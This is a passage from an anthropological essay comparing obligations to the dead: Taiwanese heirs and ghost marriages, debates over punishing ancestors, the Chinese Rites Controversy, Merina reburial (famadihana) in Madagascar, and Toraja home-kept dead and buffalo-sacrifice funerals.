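Stevan Harrell's work in another Taiwanese village, which he called Ploughshare, helps to separate descent from inheritance as grounds for the obligation. Hardly anyone there had owned land until recently, and there were no lineages. Yet most villagers told Harrell that they had to care for everyone in their main line of descent. They could hardly have owed this care in return for land they had never received. Ploughshare was a settlement of wage labourers, and Harrell wondered whether it was an anomaly, but he thought it more likely that poor farmers, fishermen and salt workers elsewhere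 in China had similar customs. Wolf, working within a mile or so of Ch'inan, found that people there recognised both grounds. In his view, each created an absolute obligation to the dead.

### Heirs and husbands for the dead

A couple without sons could adopt a boy, or bring in a husband for their daughter on condition that at least one of her sons took her father's surname and worshipped him. If a man died without arranging an heir, his relatives could still appoint one, commonly a brother's son, who became responsible for making offerings to him and inherited any property he had left.

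Otake describes a whole family line that needed this kind of help. The Huang family had died out, and a Huang woman had brought its tablet, her foster grandmother and a piece of land into the Lo family when she married. The Huang dead haunted the Los until they agreed that the woman's two grandsons would continue both lines under the double surname Lo Huang.

Parents regarded a daughter as an outsider from birth because she would marry into another family and join its ancestors. If she died unmarried, her tablet belonged on no family's altar. Wolf found that families around Sanxia usually kept the tablet in a back room because it looked so bad on the altar.

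In *The Family Ghosts*, the anthropologist David Jordan describes how families in south-western Taiwan in the 1960s found husbands for girls who had died unmarried. Traditionally, the dead girl's relatives left a red envelope in the road and hid. When a young man picked it up, they came out and told him that he was the bridegroom. If he hesitated, they could increase the dowry. In the village of Bao'an, however, nearly all the recent grooms were already married to the dead girl's sister.

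One of these grooms told Jordan his story. His wife's older sister had died in her first year. Decades later he dreamed of a woman, and his family began to have bad luck and illnesses. His mother consulted an oracle, who eventually reported that a female spirit wanted to marry him. He was sceptical, asked a second god, and then kept away from his mother-in-law's house for almost three years, hoping the ghost would lose interest. When people in his house kept falling ill, he gave in. The second god told him that she had been haunting him for twenty-four years, since she was about nineteen, so she had apparently continued to age after her death.

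For the wedding, the family made a bride out of paper and cloth, with a smiling face cut from a wall calendar and white gloves stuffed with newspaper. They put the dead woman's tablet inside the figure, and she went to her new home by taxi with a dowry of $350 and three suitcases of clothes and cloth. The groom's only obligation afterwards was to keep her tablet on his family's altar and make offerings to it as if she had married in life. He said his household had been peaceful ever since.

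Jordan did not think that the dead girls had prompted these events. Families normally tried medicine first and blamed a ghost only when they needed to explain something that medicine had failed to cure. The medium at the most popular oracle specialised in spirit marriages and rented out the equipment by the day, so families who consulted her had more or less decided on the answer already. The case still shows what they thought a dead girl could reasonably want, which was the place that marriage would have given her. In Jordan's view, she made trouble out of necessity rather than malice. Hertz's Olo Maanjan soon ended their dealings with a dead infant, whereas in Bao'an a girl who had died as a baby could return forty years later to make a claim.

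### Whether ancestors harm their descendants

Francis Hsu, a Chinese-American anthropologist, had worked in a community he called West Town, in Yunnan in south-western China. He held that people everywhere in China believed their ancestral spirits to be only benevolent, so he would not have counted these girls as evidence against ancestors. A family suffering from illness, fire, flood or a lack of sons, he wrote, might suspect a god or a ghost but never an ancestor. Freedman differed slightly. He thought that ancestors would punish descendants who neglected them, but only if provoked.

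Ahern found people in Ch'inan who were much less confident. One elderly man had had a bad back for years, and every attempt to appease the ancestor responsible had failed. His neighbours explained that this ancestor "just had a bad heart". In another story, a man bumped the incense pot in the ancestral hall and a member of his lineage died soon afterwards. When the family opened the tablet box to add the new tablet, two more people died.

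Wolf had agreed with Freedman after his first period of fieldwork. He later changed his mind and published fifteen extracts from his field notes to explain why. They include a family condemned to lasting poverty, a son who turned to banditry and three cases in which people blamed the dead for deaths in the family. Wolf reported that people most often attributed such misfortunes to neglect of worship. Going by Otake's classification and page references, six of the fifteen cases concern dead people who wanted worship, three concern punishment for bad behaviour, and two concern revenge. One involves an accidental offence and another a broken oath, and Otake left two unclassified.

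Otake combined these with examples from Ahern, Jordan, Harrell and the Taiwanese anthropologist Wang Sung-hsing. Some are actual cases and others are general remarks by villagers. The appendix lists 51.

| Reason for the harm | Individual ancestors | Ancestors as a group |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting worship | 16 | 4 |
| Accidental offence | 2 | 1 |
| Capriciousness | 1 | 2 |
| Revenge | 3 | 0 |
| Discomfort | 4 | 0 |
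| Unhappiness | 2 | 0 |
| Punishing bad behaviour | 0 | 4 |
| Someone invoked them | 0 | 2 |
| A broken oath | 0 | 3 |
| Unclassified | 6 | 1 |

Otake noticed that ancestors punished wrongdoing only as a group. Individual ancestors wanted food, company or a dry grave, much as living people do. The numbers are small, but the pattern is a problem for Ahern's own explanation. She thought villagers feared their ancestors because parents in Ch'inan disciplined their children severely and people remembered the dead as they had been in middle age. This might explain fear of a father, but it explains less well why someone would fear a whole lineage of people he had never met.

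The table also makes Ahern's most striking claim look less secure, because only three of the 51 examples involve capricious ancestors, and all three come from the same page of her book. People mostly thought the dead had some reason to be angry, which is closer to Freedman's view than to hers. The list also can't show how often people blamed ancestors, because it includes only cases in which they did and leaves out, for example, a family whose illness cleared up with penicillin.

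Part of the disagreement is about words. If people call a dead relative a ghost as soon as he starts causing trouble, Hsu's rule is true by definition. Many of the spirits in Otake's list who wanted worship had no descendants, so they were close to ghosts in Wolf's scheme. Otake concluded that even the ancestors of West Town could not be completely benevolent, since any of them might become a ghost in some situation.

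Wolf's explanation is probably the best one. When he asked people about neglecting their ancestors, they usually insisted that the ancestors would not punish them for it. After a run of misfortunes, most of the same people seriously considered that they might. He took this to be a conflict between an ideal and a fear. Researchers can therefore get opposite answers from one village by asking at different times, which is a problem for the psychologists who now study such beliefs by experiment.

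### "As if" they were present

An ancestor can make someone ill only if he is there at all, which Chinese thinkers were already debating more than two thousand years ago. The *Analects*, the collected sayings of Confucius, recommends sacrificing to the dead and to the spirits "as if" they were present. Confucius adds that when he does not take part in a sacrifice, it is as if he had not sacrificed.

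The phrase does not settle whether Confucius believed the dead were present. Someone may act as if his father were in the room because he thinks his father is there, or because he knows he is not. The second remark at least shows that Confucius cared about the state of mind of whoever made the offering, since he could have sent someone else if the point were only to get food to the dead.

Xunzi, a Confucian philosopher of the third century BCE, wrote in his essay on ritual that sacrifice expresses remembrance and longing. Educated people regard it as a human practice, he said, while the common people think of it as serving spirits. He noted that mourners bury a zither strung but untuned, and bury the carriage but take the horses home. He thought they did this to show that nobody would use these things.

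Xunzi thought that the dead have no awareness, but he still condemned anyone who treats the living generously and the dead meanly. Such a person respects people while they can notice and slights them when they cannot, which Xunzi called a kind of betrayal. Betrayal normally has a victim, which suggests that a son can wrong his dead father even though the father will never know. Xunzi could also be read as criticising only the character of the living.

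Mozi, who founded a rival school in the fifth century BCE, had already attacked a view like this. A Confucian named Gongmeng told him that there were no ghosts or spirits, and that a gentleman must learn the sacrificial rites. Mozi answered that this was like learning to receive guests when there are no guests, or making a fishing net when there are no fish.

The fishing net is the weaker comparison, because a net has no use except to catch fish. Gongmeng could have said that a sacrifice also expresses grief and respect, which are real whether or not a ghost comes to eat. People sometimes lay a place for someone who cannot come, as in Kenyatta's example of the empty chair. Mozi conceded that even if ghosts did not exist, the food would not be wasted, since relatives and neighbours would gather to eat it. He also wanted people to believe in ghosts because he thought officials would steal less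 if they expected the dead to punish them.

Mozi's objection still has some force if the question is whether people can keep up the rites without belief. Flikschuh's doubt about libations without belief applies to Xunzi's gentleman too. Xunzi would probably have replied that grief comes first and that grieving people need something to do. Graham's informants in Sichuan divided roughly as Xunzi said people would. According to Aijmer, educated people told Graham that ancestors were still human beings, whom they respected highly but did not worship as gods, while common people thought that the dead became gods. However, Graham was a missionary, and the educated people may well have known which answer would sound less like idolatry.

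### The Chinese Rites Controversy

Catholic missionaries had to decide whether the rites were worship or a mark of respect. A convert who bowed to his father's tablet was committing idolatry if the rites were worship, but if they were a mark of respect, forbidding them meant asking him to insult his family. Matteo Ricci, an Italian who helped found the Jesuit mission in China in the 1580s, allowed his converts to continue the rites. Missionaries from other orders, chiefly Dominicans and Franciscans, disagreed.

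Rome's first rulings on the rites depended on who had described them. In 1645 Pope Innocent X accepted a Dominican's account and banned them. In 1656 Alexander VII heard from a Jesuit and allowed them, provided that converts did nothing superstitious. When a Dominican asked which ruling now applied, Rome replied in 1669 that both did, each under the facts originally presented. The reply was legally consistent, but a priest in China still had to decide which facts were true.

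The Vatican at first advised tolerance. *From Rites to Insights* (Meijer, 2025) quotes a 1659 instruction in which the Vatican department for missions asked what could be sillier than importing France, Spain or Italy into China. But in 1693 Charles Maigrot, the French head of the church in Fujian, banned the rites there and sent his case to Rome.

*1700–1702*, a history of the dispute, reprints in English the letter that the Jesuits in Beijing gave the Kangxi emperor on 30 November 1700. Without mentioning the quarrel, they told him that European scholars were curious about Chinese ceremonies. They then gave their own view that the rites for ancestors served only to express love for them and to preserve the memory of the good they had done. In the Chinese text, they also denied that the ancestors' souls were in the wooden tablets and used the phrase "as if present" from the *Analects*. The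 emperor replied that all of this was very good and needed no correction.

Kangxi's answer is rather weak evidence of what Chinese people believed. The Jesuits had written it for him, and he did not know why they wanted it. They sent it to Rome with supporting statements, which Thomas, Grimaldi and Pereira published in *Brevis Relatio* in 1701. The ten witnesses, who included the emperor's younger brother, all praised the Jesuits' understanding of the rites, but they had all read a Jesuit treatise on the rites first. Kangxi could state the official teaching with authority, but he could not say what a farmer thought when he burned paper money. The Jesuits could presumably have found people within a few miles of the palace who believed that their dead parents would spend it.

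Chinese Catholics also defended the rites, though few in Rome paid much attention to their arguments. *Body, Filial Piety and Rites* (Chan 2025) studies Xia Dachang, one of fourteen who wrote in defence of the rites. Xia argued from the *Book of Rites*, a Confucian classic, that a man who cannot say for certain whether his ancestors are present at the sacrifice could not believe that they have the power to send him blessings or disasters. The classic does promise a blessing to a worthy person who sacrifices, but Xia quoted its explanation that the blessing is to have done everything one ought to do, not what the world calls a blessing. Chen Wenning's study of 28 treatises by Chinese converts, *論明清中國士人信徒對祭祖禮的探討*, finds a similar case. The converts wrote that the rites let people express affection, taught children to respect their parents and kept families and society in order. They denied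 that souls came to enjoy the food.

These arguments did not persuade Clement XI. In 1704 he approved a decree that banned the rites even for converts who declared, openly or in secret, that they meant them only as a civil honour to the dead, and he repeated the ban in 1715. In the translation in Fordham University's *The Chinese Rites Controversy, 1715*, he forbids Catholics to perform the ritual at home, in the cemetery or at a funeral, or even to stand and watch Confucian ceremonies or the worship of ancestors. Clement evidently thought that a person's private intention cannot change the meaning of a public act. Kangxi read the decree in 1721, called the Westerners "petty indeed" and said that they should no longer preach in China. Benedict XIV ended the discussion in 1742 and made missionaries swear to obey.

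Protestant missionaries later took the same position. Charles Tenney, in *The Chinese Ancestral Rites*, recalls a dispute from shortly after 1901, when he was president of a government university at Tientsin. An American missionary in charge of a new college in Shandong had refused to allow the usual ceremony for Confucius. The incoming governor, Chou Fu, offered to issue a proclamation that the ceremony was not worship. The missionary answered that it tended towards idolatry however anyone explained it, and he lost his post. Chou Fu found the objection absurd. He told Tenney that Confucians did not believe in an immortal soul, so Confucius no longer existed, and nobody could worship what did not exist. Mozi had used much the same premise to argue that such ceremonies were pointless.

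Rome changed its position in December 1939. It ruled that customs and ideas had changed over the centuries, so that ceremonies which might once have been religious now expressed only respect for ancestors or love of country. It did not say that Clement had been mistaken. The Chinese government had declared that honours to Confucius were not religious. A Catholic could now bow before his dead father, or before his father's tablet, as long as the tablet bore only his name. A tablet with the characters for "spiritual lord", which Sichuan families had asked a scholar to complete in red ink, was still a problem.

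## Reburial among the Merina of Madagascar

The Merina, who live in the northern part of Madagascar's central highlands, use the same word, *razana*, for "ancestor" and "corpse". Every few years a family may open its tomb, carry out the dead, wrap them in new cloth, dance with them and put them back. This ceremony is called the *famadihana*, or "turning of the dead".

David Graeber's *Dancing With Corpses Reconsidered* (1995) is one of the fullest descriptions of the ritual, called famadihana. Graeber, an American anthropologist, attended eight or nine ceremonies around 1990 near the town of Arivonimamo, mostly in a community called Betafo. RFI's *Malagasy Families 'Turn the Dead' With Silk and Song to Honour Ancestors* (2025) dates the ritual to the sixteenth century, but its present form seems to be much younger. According to Graeber, the word famadihana covered any transfer of a body from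 one burial place to another in the nineteenth century. Families replaced worn shrouds while they had a tomb open. Some began to open tombs just for that purpose, but not until towards 1900.

### A day at the tomb

A famadihana often begins with a dream in which a dead relative complains of being cold. People told Graeber that a family should hold one every six or seven years in any case, though the interval varied from tomb to tomb. Families who have moved away also hold them to bring their dead home. The grandest honour a particular person who died some five to ten years earlier and has not yet been rewrapped.

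An astrologer chooses the day and hour for the reburial. Under an old colonial law, the sponsors must register the names of the dead with the local government and pay a tax on each tomb. They then have two or three months to raise money, inform everyone connected with the tomb, and buy or weave the silk shrouds (*lambamena*). The night before the reburial, a few close relatives climb onto the tomb and call the dead by name, in case any have wandered off.

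The next day several hundred people walk to the tomb with musicians, photographs of the most important ancestors and the national flag, which shows that the ceremony is legal. Men dig away the earth that covers the stone door. Only relatives who still live on the ancestral land may do this, and if the sponsor lives elsewhere they often refuse to start until he gives them rum. The men go down with candles, splash rum on each body, ask for its blessing and roll it onto a mat. They shout the ancestor's name as they come up and carry the body around the tomb three times.

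During the part of the day called the "request for the blessing", women sit in rows with their legs stretched out and take the dead on their laps. Relatives pour rum and honey over the bodies and tuck coins, ginger and sweets into the cloth. A widow may put half a stick of tobacco in her own mouth and the other half in her husband's shroud. Several of these gifts are cold remedies in Arivonimamo, and relatives try to place them where the head and chest would be. At every ceremony Graeber attended, at least one woman broke down in tears, and others reminded her that this was a celebration.

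The men then wrap each body over its old cloth, without letting the body touch the ground. They bind it as tightly as they can, ideally with seven cords. Men and women dance the bodies around the tomb again, much more wildly than before, and return them to their shelves. After some short speeches, the crowd goes home. Around nightfall the astrologer comes back with a few assistants and buries charms at the tomb door to keep the ghosts in.

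### Who pays

The sponsors, who are often the widow and children of the person they are honouring, pay the main cost. Anyone who holds a rice field inherited from an ancestor must also help pay for that ancestor's shrouds, for as long as people remember him. Like the similar rule in Ch'inan, this one can bind people who are not descendants. A rich, childless woman left her land to Rakotondrazaka, a Betafo man, on condition that he look after her ancestors. When his family held a famadihana for him, they rewrapped her ancestors as well.

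Guests pay too. Rakotonarivo (2009), in *Migrations et pratiques socioculturelles dans les Hautes Terres centrales de Madagascar*, reports a 2007 survey of 335 households in Sandrandahy, a poor rural district of the Betsileo, the Merina's southern neighbours. The average household received about twenty invitations a year. The hosts feed everybody, and each guest brings a gift, usually of money. Rakotonarivo (2008), in *Ceux qui sont dispersés*, explains that the hosts must later return a gift of equal value when the guest has a similar event. A third of the migrants interviewed gave such obligations as one reason for leaving home to find work.

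A household that ignores an invitation to a reburial lets down its neighbours, whatever its members think they owe the dead. Attendance is therefore poor evidence of what people believe about ancestors.

### Scattered families and shared tombs

The anthropologist Maurice Bloch gave the classic interpretation in *Placing the Dead* (1971). Most Merina belong to large descent groups, which Bloch called "demes" because their members tend to marry one another and identify with a particular territory. In the area where Bloch worked, many families had moved away from their deme's territory long before, but they still thought of themselves as belonging there. In Graeber's summary, Bloch argued that because a dispersed deme no longer exists in daily life, its members have to put it together again among the dead.

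A Merina tomb is a single room with stone shelves along three walls. The founding ancestor lies on the highest shelf to the north or east, usually with his or her eldest child. Each of the other children has a separate shelf, where only that child's descendants have a right to lie. Cousins who grew up hundreds of miles apart can therefore point to where they will lie near each other. Tombs are made of stone, while houses are usually made of mud brick. Bloch thought that by gathering and arranging the dead, people create a picture of a timeless order, separate from birth, fertility and the accidents of ordinary life.

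There is good evidence for the claim about scattered families. Most of the people with rights in Betafo's tombs lived elsewhere. In Sandrandahy, 61 per cent of the migrants had been away for at least five years, yet Rakotonarivo found that 42 per cent of those living elsewhere visited at least once a year. Migrants whose households had more famadihana invitations also sent home more money on average. Jules Rakotoarisoa, a retired truck driver who fed about 300 relatives at a famadihana in 2016, told the magazine Roads & Kingdoms that it was a chance for the family to get to know each other.

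However, dispersal cannot be the whole explanation, because families who have stayed together also hold these ceremonies. One of the largest in Betafo honoured a former colonial official who had managed to keep all thirteen of his children in his village. His family opened four tombs before perhaps a thousand guests. The order inside a tomb is also less permanent than it looks, because people build new tombs and move some of the dead into them, which may leave whole walls of shelves empty in the old ones.

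If Bloch is right, the rite mainly serves the living, who need a group to belong to. It may also fulfil the wish of a dead migrant who had hoped to lie beside his parents, but Bloch's explanation does not depend on the dead wanting anything.

### An ancestor who burned down a town

Graeber drew attention to what people thought the dead would do if they did not get their way. A Betafo woman named Irina told him about Andrianambololona, the ancestor of the local nobles, whose tomb stands in the middle of the village. She said that in 1931 he appeared to someone in a dream and announced that the dead in his tomb were cold. His descendants quickly organised a famadihana but forgot to rewrap his three retainers, who lay slightly apart at the foot of the tomb. The afternoon after they finished, the town caught fire and burned to the ground. The next morning he appeared to the same person again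 and warned, "If you don't wrap us all, next time I'll kill you outright." The family opened the tombs again.

Irina thought this ancestor was unusually "arrogant and cruel". Several other people told Graeber much the same story, but the few older men he asked denied that it had happened. Graeber did not establish whether there had been a fire. He was more interested in why people in one village spoke so differently about their ancestors.

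Ancestors affected daily life mainly through *fady*, or taboos. Some sounded like ordinary morality, such as not stealing from relatives. Others were comic. The ancestor of a neighbouring group had stuffed himself with caterpillars during a brush fire, realised how stupid this was, and cursed his descendants never to eat them. The punishments were severe. Hail destroyed the crops of someone who had grown garlic in the wrong place, and lightning killed a man who had tried to move a body against the rules of its tomb. Graeber noted that people would have condemned such acts by a living person as the worst kind of witchcraft.

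Living parents had a similar power. A father could curse a disobedient child never to have children, or never to enter the family tomb. A blessing, or *tsodrano*, removed a restriction. When teenagers from one village complained that they could not avoid pork while studying in the capital, the elders blew water over them and freed the whole deme from the taboo. A widow who wants to remarry must ask her dead husband for his blessing. She brings two stones to his tomb, throws the "stone of the dead" at it and takes the "stone of the living" home. Her husband evidently has a claim on her that he can release. In the rite as Graeber describes it, however, he has no chance to refuse, unlike the dead of Luang-Sermata.

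Graeber concluded that when people ask for a blessing at a famadihana, they are largely asking the dead to leave them alone. When he asked what the ceremony achieved, people thought for a while and mentioned health or prosperity in general terms. When he asked what would happen if they did not hold it, they answered at once that their children would die, or that they would fall ill or become poor. He never heard of anyone sponsoring a famadihana to cure an illness or to help with a business plan.

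### How the dead lose their names

Graeber also argued that the living turn this violence back on their ancestors. The binding and dancing crush the bones. After twenty years and several ceremonies, a body has turned to red dust, and nobody can tell what was flesh from what was cloth. Families can then wrap two or more of the dead together. They usually start by adding children who died young to a parent's bundle, then move on to adults who have no living descendants to buy them shrouds. They often wrap wives with their husbands. Several people told Graeber that they combined bodies to save money on cloth.

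The names disappear as well. Apart from one or two famous founders, nearly all the names called out at the tombs belonged to relatives who had died in the previous ten or fifteen years. Most older tombs contained at least one large bundle known only as "combined great ancestors". Few families wrote the names down, though almost everyone could have found somebody to do it. The Merina dead lose their individual standing at about the same stage as Mbiti's living-dead, but their relatives help to bring this about.

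Families continue to care for their dead after merging them. They still give the combined bundle new shrouds, and it can grow to two or three times the size of a living person. But nobody can single out a woman inside it to ask for her blessing, or remember what she in particular wanted. People do not always regard this as a loss. Jules Rakotoarisoa's parents died within a few months of each other in 2013. The family wrapped them in one shroud and wrote their nicknames and "Married 08-08-2016" on the blanket around it.

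On Graeber's reading, the rite gives the ancestor who complained of the cold his silk, but it also harms the dead. Most Merina men, he writes, wanted to become famous ancestors with large tombs, and the rite slowly defeats that ambition for nearly all of them. Their sons gain from this, since a father's lasting fame leaves little room for theirs, but they can expect their own children to do the same to them.

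Graeber admitted that participants were unlikely to offer this interpretation or even agree with it. He pointed out that *famadihana* can also mean "betrayal", and that the phrase for wrapping the ancestors sounds like one for killing them, but he never heard anyone in Betafo mention either. He has strong evidence of what people did to the bodies, but much weaker evidence of their reasons.

Many participants describe something closer to love. AFP's *Plague alert over Madagascar's dance with the dead* quotes a mother at a 2017 ceremony who held the wrapped body of her son, who had died at the age of three. She said she was happy to see him again and "to fulfil my duty". Fitahina, 25, told RFI she had come to meet a grandmother who died before she was born, and planned to tell her the good and bad things in her life. One young man at the 2017 ceremony was going to ask his ancestors for success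 in his school exams, a more specific request than anything Graeber's informants hoped for.

These interviews do not refute Graeber, because people are likely to give journalists the official view on a feast day. Graeber had heard that view from the older men. Wolf had the same difficulty in Taiwan. One person can also both love and fear the dead. Irina, who told the story of the fire, was Rakotondrazaka's daughter. She wept over his body at his famadihana, and he regularly appeared in her dreams to protect her. In another dream he scolded her and suddenly turned into a bound corpse.

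The danger may lessen with time, as Hertz thought it did for the dead of Borneo. The University of Wrocław's *Obrzęd famadihana* describes the spirit of a dead person as dangerous at first and gradually calmed by prayer. But by 1931 Andrianambololona had been dead so long that people had long since forgotten his sons' names. A married couple in Betafo gave Graeber a different explanation. Someone had stolen spare shrouds from Andrianambololona's tomb soon after a famadihana, and Graeber wondered why the thief had not been afraid. The couple answered that the ancestor was no longer cold. The husband said he was "really nothing but a pile of dust" until he felt cold again.

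### People without ancestors

About a third of the Merina are descended from slaves. Between about 1820 and 1850, Merina armies captured hundreds of thousands of people elsewhere in Madagascar and took them to the highlands. *Painful memories* (Graeber 1997) explains that the Merina called slaves "lost people" because capture had cut them off from their ancestors and their land. Most had no proper stone tombs. Their companions buried them in simple graves or improvised pits, often with people of quite different descent.

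After emancipation in 1896, former slaves began to build stone tombs, usually by pooling the money of several families. The tombs gave them somewhere to hold a famadihana but not an ancestral territory. Nearly all the descendants of free Merina say that their ancestors forbid them to marry the descendants of slaves or to sell them ancestral land, and these taboos help to hold free families together. When they do sell them land, they charge a vastly inflated price. Without land, a family cannot keep its children nearby, and there may be nobody left to look after the tomb, which makes it hard for the descendants of slaves to become ancestors.

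Graeber tells the story of Rainitaba, a slave in Betafo who died before emancipation. According to his descendant Razanamavo, he had been a Betsileo nobleman before his capture. He told his family to release his body into the river instead of putting it in a tomb, and he promised them a great blessing if they did. They were embarrassed and gave him an ordinary grave. Around 1910, several families of former slaves built a tomb together, and his daughter had his body wrapped and moved to one of its best shelves. When the family next opened the tomb, they found only an empty cloth. Rainitaba told his daughter in a dream that he had turned into a snake and gone to live in the waters east of the village.

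The shelf was an honour by Merina standards, but it was not what he had asked for. Razanamavo believed that the family had lost its blessing because it had ignored his wishes. His descendants became poor and scattered. She herself lived in an outbuilding lent by a neighbour, and most people in Betafo thought the family had died out.

Graeber found that the descendants of slaves were more likely than their neighbours to insist that ancestors brought them real benefits. He suspected that they also felt a more sincere piety towards the dead, but said it was hard to be certain. His theory of the punishing ancestor is therefore mainly about people who have more ancestors than they want. *Rethinking Ancestors and Colonial Power in Madagascar* (2001), which compares two peoples from the east coast and the far south of the island, found that they too had mixed attitudes, believing that the power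 of ancestors could enable or enslave them.

A famadihana could include outsiders. At Rakotondrazaka's, the family first opened a grave containing a single nameless skeleton. They presumed that the man had died in a poison ordeal, a precolonial test for witchcraft, and that his own relatives had refused to let him into their tomb. He had appeared to Rakotondrazaka's eldest son in a dream many years earlier, and the family had included him ever since.

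### Money, churches, plague and theft

Families were still holding these ceremonies in 2026. allAfrica's *Une cérémonie d'exhumation vire au drame* (2026) covers one in August at which relatives found a participant dead in a river. But the cost deters some people. The anthropologist Annie Raharinirina told RFI in 2025 that families save for years, sell their cattle or go into debt. She said that young people in the cities hardly practise the rite any more, while many in the countryside still do. *Ni corps ni linceul* (2026), an editorial in L'Express de Madagascar, complains more generally that poverty has reduced what people do for the dead, and that the small private burials of the Covid years became a habit. However, allAfrica's *Madagascar's Youth Revive Ancestral Rites in Search of Identity* (2026) describes young people returning to ancestral rites, though not to famadihana in particular.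 None of these reports counts ceremonies, so it is hard to say how far the practice has declined.

Christianity has divided some families over reburial but has not ended the rite. WWRN's *In Madagascar, digging up the dead divides families*, an older press report, describes relatives who quarrel over whether to hold a reburial. It also describes many people who combine Christian belief with the idea that ancestors can ask the Creator to bless or curse the living. Around Arivonimamo, crosses had replaced the standing stones on top of the tombs, in the same position above the founder's head.

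Public health rules conflict with the rite more directly. Plague recurs in the highlands, and officials fear that opening a victim's tomb could spread it. In 2017, during an outbreak that had killed 124 people, AFP reported that plague victims had to be placed in an anonymous mausoleum instead of a tomb that could be reopened. The health ministry's chief of staff said that the bacteria could still infect people who handled a body. Epidemiologists had also noticed that the plague season coincided with the famadihana season, although the overlap does not prove that one causes the other. For a Merina family, the rule keeps an innocent relative out of the family tomb, just as a father's curse keeps out a disobedient son.

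Some families evaded the rule by digging up their dead in secret. Others denied the danger, and one regular participant told AFP that the plague was "a lie". People had resisted such measures before. In her study of how the Merina interpreted plague, the historian Faranirina Esoavelomandroso found that people regarded the preventive measures as sacrilege, according to allAfrica's *Des mesures sanitaires assimilées à l'oppression* (2026). allAfrica's *Honorer les morts à tout prix* (2026) gives her example of peasants near Ambatolampy who broke the rules because failing to honour their dead pained them so much. Ordinary burials still carry a risk. In November 2026, six members of one family died within two weeks in the Betsileo region that includes Sandrandahy, and their relatives buried them before anyone identified the cause, according to allAfrica's *Six cas de peste confirmés dans l'Amoron'i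 Mania* (2026). Health workers confirmed six cases of plague in the region and gave preventive treatment to 750 contacts.

Thieves have been taking bones from tombs since the 1990s, and the police have not identified the buyers. Thieves broke into five tombs in the Ambohidratrimo district in one night in mid-2026. allAfrica's *Des profanateurs pillent cinq tombes* (2026) reports that they emptied two and took the long bones, but left a third tomb alone because a recent burial still smelled. L'Express de Madagascar wrote that many families now have no *razana* left, and that the thefts cast doubt on the belief that the dead watch over the living.

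In 2019, thieves took all the bones from the family tomb of a man named Narilala, including those of his wife. He told a reporter for allAfrica's *Des familles empêchées de rendre hommage à leurs proches* (2026) that they had left only scraps of silk on the shelves. Under Mbiti's rule, his wife would still have her place in the community because he remembers her. But the family has stopped making its yearly visit to the tomb on 1 November since the theft.

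## Toraja families who keep their dead at home as sick persons

A Merina family meets its dead at the tomb. The Toraja, about half a million people in the highlands of South Sulawesi, Indonesia, may first keep a dead relative in the house for months or years. During that time they bring her food and talk to her. They call her *to makula'*, a sick person, or more literally someone who is hot or feverish, rather than dead.

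### From the last breath to the tomb

Indo Lai, a Toraja noblewoman, had been dead for three years when a reporter came to stay in her house. Vice's *The Best Place on Earth to Die* describes her lying fully dressed on a wooden bed, with a bowl of rice beside her hand. Her body had no smell because someone had embalmed it with tea and formalin. Families used to put the body in a temporary coffin and burn pine, citrus and other aromatic leaves beneath it for a month or two. The anthropologist Roxana Waterson writes in *Paths and Rivers* (2009) that relatives who sat with the body politely ignored the smell. Most families now inject preservatives, although some people complain that this softens the bones. They want the bones to last because bones in the family tomb are supposed to bring blessings to descendants.

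A *to makula'* lies east to west, as living people do when they sleep. According to *Biological death or symbolic death*, a note in a French research archive, the family feeds the person throughout this time. Claudio Sieber Photography's *Death rituals of Toraja in Southern Sulawesi, Indonesia* describes a man named Pairuan, who took a bowl of rice and a glass of water up to the room where his father, Pong Masak, had been for more than eleven years, and told him to wake up for lunch. Sieber reports in *Living with corpses* that some families also offer cigarettes.

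The sick person becomes a dead one when the funeral begins. In *Colour and Anti-colour in the Death Ritual of the Toraja*, Nooy-Palm and Schefold place the change when drums and a gong open the rites. Relatives then move and turn the body and start to wail, and from that point they speak of a *to mate*, a dead man. Waterson describes a similar change, in which the family brings the body to the front of the house and turns it to lie south to north, with the head towards Puya, the land of the dead.

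Sources differ on this timing. In the western area of Malimbong, where Waterson lived, a funeral of nine nights or more has two stages. The family makes the first sacrifices within days of the death, then waits, perhaps for years, before the final ceremony. Waterson places the turning of the body near the end of this wait, whereas in the French archive's account the sickness ends with the first funeral. Customs vary between districts, which may explain the difference.

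For a high-ranking person's final ceremony, people carry the body to a special field outside the village and place it in a bamboo tower. Guests arrive in groups with pigs and buffaloes and parade them around the field for everyone to admire. The buffaloes fight each other before the men kill them. Someone then throws down shares of meat from a high platform for particular houses and guests, in an order that shows their rank. At night people join hands in a circle and sing about the dead person's life.

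The family kills one more buffalo the next morning and takes the body to a tomb, usually a chamber cut into a cliff. Each tomb belongs to a house from which a group of relatives trace their descent. Because people trace descent through both parents, a dead man may have rights in several tombs, and the two sides of his family sometimes come to blows over him. Waterson (1995) writes in *Houses, Graves and the Limits of Kinship Groupings among the Sa'dan Toraja* that it is a serious offence to put a body in a tomb where it has no right to be.

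The songs for people of high rank describe the journey of the *bombo*, a spirit that looks exactly like the person but has no substance. It goes with the body to the funeral field and then travels on alone, past distant vegetable gardens and into empty hills. There it visits a market where birds trade sand for pebbles, and then reaches two palm trees that form a bridge into the sky. Life in Puya is much like life in the village, except that nobody lights a fire, and the buffaloes and pigs from the funeral go there too. By the end of the song, the dead person has become a deified ancestor who sends good harvests to the living.

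Families may see the body again. In a north-western village in the 1980s, the anthropologist Coville observed a yearly ceremony called *ma'nene'*, in which the whole community cared for its ancestors. Michigan Public's *The Dead Live With Their Loved Ones on This Indonesian Island* (2019) describes communities that take out the dead every few years and dress them in fresh clothes, often with new sunglasses. Merina relatives gradually reduce their ancestors to shared dust, whereas a Toraja body dressed this way is still recognisable as one person, at least while it holds together.

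### Why the wait is so long

The long wait is mainly for people of rank. By custom, a commoner or a descendant of slaves has a one-night funeral, with one buffalo and at least five pigs. The family can hold a three-night funeral if it kills an extra buffalo and gives half of it to the village nobles. A nine-buffalo funeral in Malimbong involves thirty separate offerings and thirty-three pigs, and at this level the family keeps the body at home between the two stages. Moving the final ceremony to the field outside the village requires at least sixteen buffaloes, and a permanent wooden effigy of the dead person requires thirty-six. Indo Lai's funeral involved nearly a hundred buffaloes, and a few families have killed hundreds. During the influenza pandemic of 1918, relatives who could not find even a pig struck the side of the pigsty instead.

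In 2000 an ordinary black buffalo cost 3.5 to 4 million rupiah, and a schoolteacher earned 1.2 million a month. Sixteen buffaloes would have cost about four years of the teacher's pay. Spotted buffaloes, which are rare and prized for their looks, cost ten to twelve times as much as black ones. In 2002 a man from the north planned to honour his dead wife with twenty-six of them, and no doubt also to impress her aristocratic family. In the end he and his relatives killed eighteen, worth roughly two hundred ordinary buffaloes. Sieber puts the cost of the most expensive funerals at up to half a million US dollars.

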